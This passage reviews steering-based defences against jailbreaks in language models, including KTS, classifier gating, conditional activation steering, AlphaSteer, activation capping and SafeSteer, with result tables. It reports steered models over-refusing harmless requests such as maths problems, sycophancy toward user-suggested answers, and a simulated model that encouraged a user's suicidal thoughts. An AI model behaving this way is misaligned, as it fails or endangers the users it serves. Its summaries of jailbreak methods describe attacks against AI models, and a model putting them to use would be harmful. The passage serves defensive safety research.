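| KTS | 0 | 68% | 28% | 38% | 6.63 |
| KTS | 1 | 35% | 41% | 44% | 6.61 |
| KTS | 1.5 | 22% | 39% | 38% | 6.24 |

At a strength of 1, the KTS model chose the suggested answer 35% of the time and the correct answer 41% of the time, compared with 41% and 37% for the original model. The KTS model did better on every measure at both strengths.

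Part of that lead existed before steering, since the unsteered KTS model was three percentage points less sycophantic than the original and scored 0.10 higher on MT-Bench. At a strength of 1.5, steering lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.39 for the KTS model and by 0.40 for the original, so KTS prevented almost none of that loss. Accuracy is better evidence for transfer. On questions with a suggestion, it rose by 11 percentage points in the KTS model and by 5 in the original between strengths of 0 and 1.5.

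The KTS model's accuracy also rose from 38% to 44% at a strength of 1 when the user suggested no answer. Reduced deference to the user would not explain that gain. The vector comes from the difference between correct answers and suggested ones, so it may also push the model towards correct answers in general.

A system prompt telling the original model to use its own judgment helped less. The model gave the suggested answer 56% of the time and was correct 34% of the time. Combining the prompt with a vector at 1.5 reduced suggested answers to 9%, but the model gave more wrong answers of other kinds, and accuracy fell to 23%, below the unsteered model's 28%.

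In their conclusion, Stickland and colleagues put the reduction in sycophancy at 45%, which does not match the table either. The fall from 71% to 35% is a reduction of 51%, or 49% measured from the KTS model's own starting point of 68%, so here the error understates the reduction. The researchers did not fine-tune a model against sycophancy for comparison, so it is unclear whether DPO would have beaten steering here as well.

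### Limits of the experiments

All of these results come from Llama-2-chat-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model released in 2023. It had already gone through extensive safety training, so the jailbreak success rate started low and had little room to fall. Larger or newer models may tolerate steering better without KTS, or may respond differently to KTS training.

The prefill test is too small to distinguish methods that differ by only one or two successes. With 37 successes in 50 attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 84%. The drop from 46 successes to 37 under the strongest vector is probably real, since the requests were the same.

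More repetitions would only partly fix the uncertainty in MT-Bench. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four AI judges grade the same answers ten times on three benchmarks, including MT-Bench. For the main judge, four to six of every nine pairs of neighbours in the rankings remained statistically indistinguishable, mainly because there were too few prompts rather than because the judge changed its verdicts. Ayyagari recommends repeating the grading at least five times and publishing margins of error. For KTS, a larger set of benign requests would help more than repetition.

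Such a set should include requests that sound dangerous but are not, like asking how to kill a process on a computer. A refusal vector is most likely to cause mistaken refusals on these requests, and MT-Bench was not built to test for them. Another useful control would be a random vector of the same size. The jailbreak grader counts nonsense as safe, so if the random vector also lowered attack success, some of the apparent protection would come from disrupting the model's output rather than from refusal.

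Steering may also have made some attacks more successful, which the averages would not show. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a review of research on the technique, reports that the effect of the same vector varies widely between inputs, and that for some concepts steering has the opposite of the intended effect. The review also criticises the habit of testing each steering method on its own custom dataset. The KTS jailbreak test does this, with its own requests and grading instructions, so its success rates are hard to compare with those in other papers.

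Independent replication would address several of these problems at once, but none appears to have been published.

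## What other ways are there to spare harmless requests?

With KTS, developers still apply the steering vector to harmless requests, but they train the model to tolerate it. Other methods avoid steering those requests, steer them less strongly, or use no steering after training.

### Gating

Gating means steering only the requests that a classifier marks as suspicious. Stickland and colleagues tried two classifiers, and they meant KTS to protect the benign requests that such a classifier flags by mistake.

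One was a logistic probe, which multiplies each number in the model's hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the request is harmful. The probe adds almost no computation, because the model computes the hidden state anyway. The researchers trained it on 7,500 prompts, half of them plain questions and half the same questions inside 25 jailbreak formats. Both halves included benign questions, so the probe could not just learn to flag every jailbreak format.

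Probes on early layers worked poorly, so the researchers chose layer 20 of 32, the lowest layer whose probe classified clearly more than 60% of MT-Bench questions as safe. The refusal vectors act on layers 2 to 22, so by the time the probe classifies a prompt, the prompt has already passed through most of the layers that should have been steered. This didn't matter in the experiment, because the researchers took each finished answer from either the steered or the unsteered model. A real server would have to process flagged prompts twice or accept weaker steering of the prompt.

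The other classifier was Llama Guard 2, a separate model from Meta. Running it alongside a 7-billion-parameter assistant roughly doubles the memory needed. The extra memory matters less for a larger assistant.

The probe classified 80% of MT-Bench questions as safe, and Llama Guard 2 classified all of them as safe. On the jailbreak test, the probe flagged 67% of prompts and Llama Guard 2 flagged 70%. Some of the prompts they missed were ambiguous, such as requests for fiction about a crime. The table shows the results at a steering strength of 0.5. Without steering, the original model had a jailbreak success rate of 20.3% and an MT-Bench score of 6.53.

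| Model | Classifier | Jailbreak success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 19.3% | 6.05 |
| Original | probe | 19.6% | 6.43 |
| Original | Llama Guard 2 | 20.0% | 6.53 |
| KTS | none | 17.7% | 6.43 |
| KTS | probe | 19.6% | 6.59 |
| KTS | Llama Guard 2 | 19.2% | 6.63 |

With Llama Guard 2, both models kept their full unsteered MT-Bench scores because none of those questions was steered. But steering then lowered the KTS model's jailbreak success rate by only 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.7 without a classifier. More than half of the benefit came from steering the 30% of prompts that Llama Guard 2 considered safe. These differences amount to a few dozen prompts at most, so the exact share is uncertain.

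The better the classifier, the less KTS helps. When steering at 0.5 applied to every question, the original model lost 0.48 points and the KTS model lost 0.20. The probe flagged a fifth of the questions, and a fifth of those losses is about 0.10 and 0.04, which matches what the two models lost with the probe in place. KTS therefore reduced the loss by 0.28 points without a classifier, by 0.06 with the probe and not at all with Llama Guard 2.

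MT-Bench is an easy test for a classifier, though, because its questions look nothing like attacks. Even if a classifier flags none of the 80 questions, its false alarm rate on similar questions could still be nearly 4%. Requests about medication, security software or crime novels would probably trigger more false alarms, so KTS would help more.

An accurate classifier also weakens the case for steering, because a server could instead give flagged requests a different system prompt, LoRA weights or model, as Stickland and colleagues point out. Their harsher system prompt reduced jailbreaks more than the vector did but ruined ordinary answers, which wouldn't happen if the classifier never flagged ordinary requests. Prompting is a strong alternative in any case, since Yang and colleagues found no steering method that beat a well-written prompt at expressing a concept.

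### Conditional activation steering

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) describes a method that uses a second vector to determine when to steer. This condition vector represents the kind of request that should trigger steering. At one chosen layer, the method computes the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the condition vector. The similarity is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The method steers the model only if the similarity falls on the chosen side of a threshold.

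The developer has to choose the layer, the threshold and the side. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) describes the usual procedure: try all combinations over the first 15 layers and keep the one that best separates example requests. According to the original paper, the method is highly sensitive to these choices. The check runs only while the model reads the prompt, so it adds very little computation.

Two later papers show how that sensitivity can hurt benign users. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that three models with conditional activation steering scored 0% on both school and competition maths. The researchers blame the threshold rule. On Llama-3.1-8B, they found that most maths problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused them. Under the same rule, the model still answered 90% of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

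In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on Llama-3.1-8B and also found that the resulting threshold flagged many maths questions. Another gate, which compares each request with typical harmful and harmless examples, let many harmful prompts through. They propose averaging the similarity to the refusal vector over all layers and steering only when the average is positive. The average measures whether the model already tends towards refusal, and it separated maths from attacks more reliably. It could miss a jailbreak that works by removing that tendency.

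Both teams were promoting their own replacements, and a more careful search might have avoided a score of zero. Still, a threshold fitted to one collection of requests can fail badly on another, and the developer may not notice without testing requests on the right subject.

Papers often abbreviate conditional activation steering to CAST. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) uses the same abbreviation for an unrelated method, which removes the part of a steering vector that weakens safety.

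### AlphaSteer: a vector that depends on the request

AlphaSteer has no yes-or-no gate. It replaces the fixed steering vector with a matrix Δ multiplied by the hidden state:

h' = h + kΔh

The aim is for Δh to be close to zero when the request is benign and close to the refusal vector when it is harmful. Sheng and colleagues construct the matrix for each steered layer as follows:

1. Run the model on about 14,000 benign prompts and record the hidden state at the final token of each.
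2. Find the directions in which these hidden states have almost no extent. If they had none at all, these directions would form the null space of the benign data. Real data are rarely that tidy, so the researchers typically treat the emptiest 60% of directions as empty.
3. Build a projection matrix P that erases everything in a hidden state except its part along those directions. For a benign request, almost nothing is left.
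4. Run the model on 2,000 harmful prompts. Use linear regression to find a matrix M for which MPh comes close to the refusal vector on every one of them, with a penalty that keeps M from overfitting. The final matrix is Δ = MP.

Suppose again that a hidden state held only two numbers and that the refusal vector was (3, −1). Benign requests produce states such as (2, 0) and (5, 0), so the second number is the empty direction, and P keeps only that. A harmful request produces (2, 1), which P turns into (0, 1). The regression finds a matrix that turns (0, 1) into (3, −1). A benign state of (5, 0) gets no steering. An unusual benign request at (4, 0.1) gets (0.3, −0.1), a tenth of the full vector, whereas a gate might have applied all of it.

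Sheng and colleagues tested this against seven kinds of jailbreak, none of which appeared in the fitting data. They measured usefulness with 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, two sets of maths problems, and AlpacaEval, which compares answers with a reference and on which the unsteered model scores 50. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Jailbreaks refused | Safe questions answered | AlpacaEval | Competition maths | School maths | Average usefulness |
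|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.0% | 92.4% | 50.0 | 45% | 81% | 67.1 |
| Plain refusal vector | 100% | 4.0% | 10.4 | 37% | 65% | 29.1 |
| Conditional activation steering | 80.6% | 90.0% | 31.1 | 0% | 0% | 30.2 |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 48.1 | 46% | 84% | 67.3 |

The jailbreak averages are those printed in the paper. Averaging its seven separate scores gives slightly higher figures for three rows: 49.4% without steering, 83.1% for conditional activation steering and 92.7% for AlphaSteer. By either set of averages, AlphaSteer kept most of the plain vector's protection, and it kept almost all of the model's usefulness. On this model, it was weakest against an attack that hides requests in a code, stopping 63% of those attempts.

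The method protects benign requests better when the 14,000 prompts cover more of what users ask. With 3,000 prompts, average usefulness fell from 67.3 to 52.9, and the model answered only 58% of the safe questions that sound dangerous. The prompts don't need to include every subject, however. When the researchers removed all maths from the benign prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's maths scores did not fall, and the other two models' scores fell by at most four points. Maths problems evidently share most of their directions with other ordinary requests.

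AlphaSteer takes more computation than ordinary steering because it adds a multiplication by a full matrix at every steered layer. Each new target behaviour also needs a new fit, with examples of requests to steer and requests to leave alone. The fit took 90 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for fine-tuning the model to refuse on the same amount of data. AlphaSteer also beat the fine-tuned model, which refused 68.6% of jailbreaks and scored 56.9 for usefulness, whereas fine-tuning with DPO beat steering in the KTS paper. Sheng and colleagues did not test large models or reasoning models.

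### Benign requests that resemble attacks

General benchmarks may not show that a model has become worse at handling harmless requests that resemble an attack. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 400 cases in which a model had given a harmful answer. For each case, they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten similar but harmless requests. Five of the harmless requests keep the structure of the harmful one but ask for something innocent, and five reuse its alarming words in a harmless context.

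They applied AlphaSteer, conditional activation steering, unconditional steering and AdaSteer, which adjusts the strength to how harmful a request looks, to four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A method that strongly suppressed the harmful variants could also make a model refuse many of the benign neighbours, even when scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, barely changed. MT-Bench doesn't measure these refusals either, so a gated or KTS-trained model's good scores are little evidence that it will answer harmless requests from a novelist or a security engineer.

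### Activation capping

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) change a hidden state only when it drifts too far in one direction. They had models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the models' hidden states. They then subtracted the average hidden state over the characters from the average for the model's normal behaviour. This gave a direction, v, that measures how much the model is acting as its usual assistant self.

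Activation capping sets a floor, τ, for the hidden state's component along that direction:

h' = h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the component of h along v, assuming v has length 1. If the component is above the floor, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula adds enough of v to bring it up to the floor. With v = (1, 0) and a floor of 3, the state (5, 1) stays the same and (2, 2) becomes (3, 2), whereas adding a fixed vector would change both.

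Lu and colleagues set the floor at the 25th percentile of the components they recorded, which was close to the average for normal assistant replies. Many ordinary replies must therefore fall slightly below it and get a small correction. The method spares them mainly because the correction is no larger than the shortfall. Capping a single layer did little, so the researchers capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

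They tested it on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play a character who would comply. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no measured loss on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, school maths and emotional intelligence. They had chosen the layers and the floor using these same tests, so the results may somewhat overstate how well capping works. Many attacks still worked. Without capping, 65% to 89% succeeded, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would leave roughly 26% to 35%.

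Capping can also help in harmful conversations that a jailbreak classifier would probably not flag because they contain no attack. In one simulated conversation, a lonely user grew attached to Llama 3.3 70B, and the model drifted from its normal behaviour until it encouraged the user's thoughts of suicide. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, the model recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

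Capping corrects only this kind of drift, so it does not help when a harmful request leaves the model acting as its usual self. Lu and colleagues did not test prefill attacks or reasoning models.

### SafeSteer: learning from a steered model

Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, use steering only during training. (A steering method from 2025 has the same name.) They add a refusal vector to a copy of the model, which then refuses almost everything, including at least 96% of 805 harmless instructions. A student model, which starts as the same model without the vector, learns from this copy to refuse harmful requests.

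The student writes eight replies to each of 100 harmful requests. At each token, training pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, using the KL formula but adding up the terms for only 50 tokens:

loss = sum over the 50 safety tokens of P(student) × ln(P(student) / P(teacher))

The researchers choose tokens whose probability the vector raises most consistently during refusals, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful". This restriction is meant to stop the student from copying the teacher's other behaviour. KTS trains in the opposite direction, making a steered model behave more like the unsteered one on benign requests.

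Choosing the wrong tokens can make the model more vulnerable to attacks. When Li and colleagues selected them from the unsteered Llama-3-8B's replies instead of the teacher's, the list filled up with line breaks. The model learned to insert blank paragraphs instead of refusing, so attack success on one benchmark rose from 1% to 75%.

With the proper selection, the results varied by model family. The table gives averages over seven safety tests and five capability tests, in which the model always generated its most likely next token.

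| Model | Attack success, before | After | Capability, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% | 0.91% | 71.68 | 71.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% | 1.48% | 68.90 | 69.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% | 4.06% | 63.61 | 62.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% | 3.54% | 63.64 | 63.18 |

Attack success fell by about two thirds on the Qwen models and much less on the Llama models. Capability held up when the models always chose the most likely token, but not always when they sampled tokens according to their probabilities, as chatbots often do. With sampling, Llama-3.2-3B's average score fell from 60.1 to 55.6, and its score on competition maths fell from 35.4% to 23.8%. Training had apparently changed the probabilities of less likely tokens even where the most likely token stayed the same.

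Few of the teacher's false refusals carried over. On the 805 harmless instructions, the refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 4.0% for Qwen3-4B and from 1.4% to 2.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, and barely changed for the Llama models. The safety tests are mostly direct harmful requests, and the original models already refused nearly all of them, so the tests are little guide to how the method handles jailbreaks like those in the KTS paper.

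### What each method needs

| Method | Retraining | Harmful examples | Classifier | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTS | once, then vectors can change | to make the refusal vector | no | damage remains under strong steering |
| Gating | no | to train the classifier | yes | missed attacks go unsteered |
| Conditional activation steering | no | for both vectors and the threshold | built-in threshold | can flag whole subjects, such as maths |
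| AlphaSteer | no | about 2,000 | no | needs broad benign data |
| Activation capping | no | only to tune the settings | no | covers only drift from the assistant role |
| SafeSteer | for every change | 100, plus 160 for the vector | no | small gains on Llama, and users can't be treated differently |

A developer who can't retrain the model has to choose among the four methods in the middle. A developer who expects to need many different vectors benefits more from KTS, because AlphaSteer must be refitted and SafeSteer retrained for each behaviour.

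The published scores can't be used to rank these methods against KTS, because the tests used different models and graders, and the attacks succeeded at different rates before any defence. Those rates were about 20% in the KTS jailbreak test, about 50% to 80% in the AlphaSteer tests (depending on the model), at least 65% in the capping tests and at most about 5% in the SafeSteer tests. A fair comparison would run all the methods on one model with the same attacks, and with benign requests that resemble those attacks.
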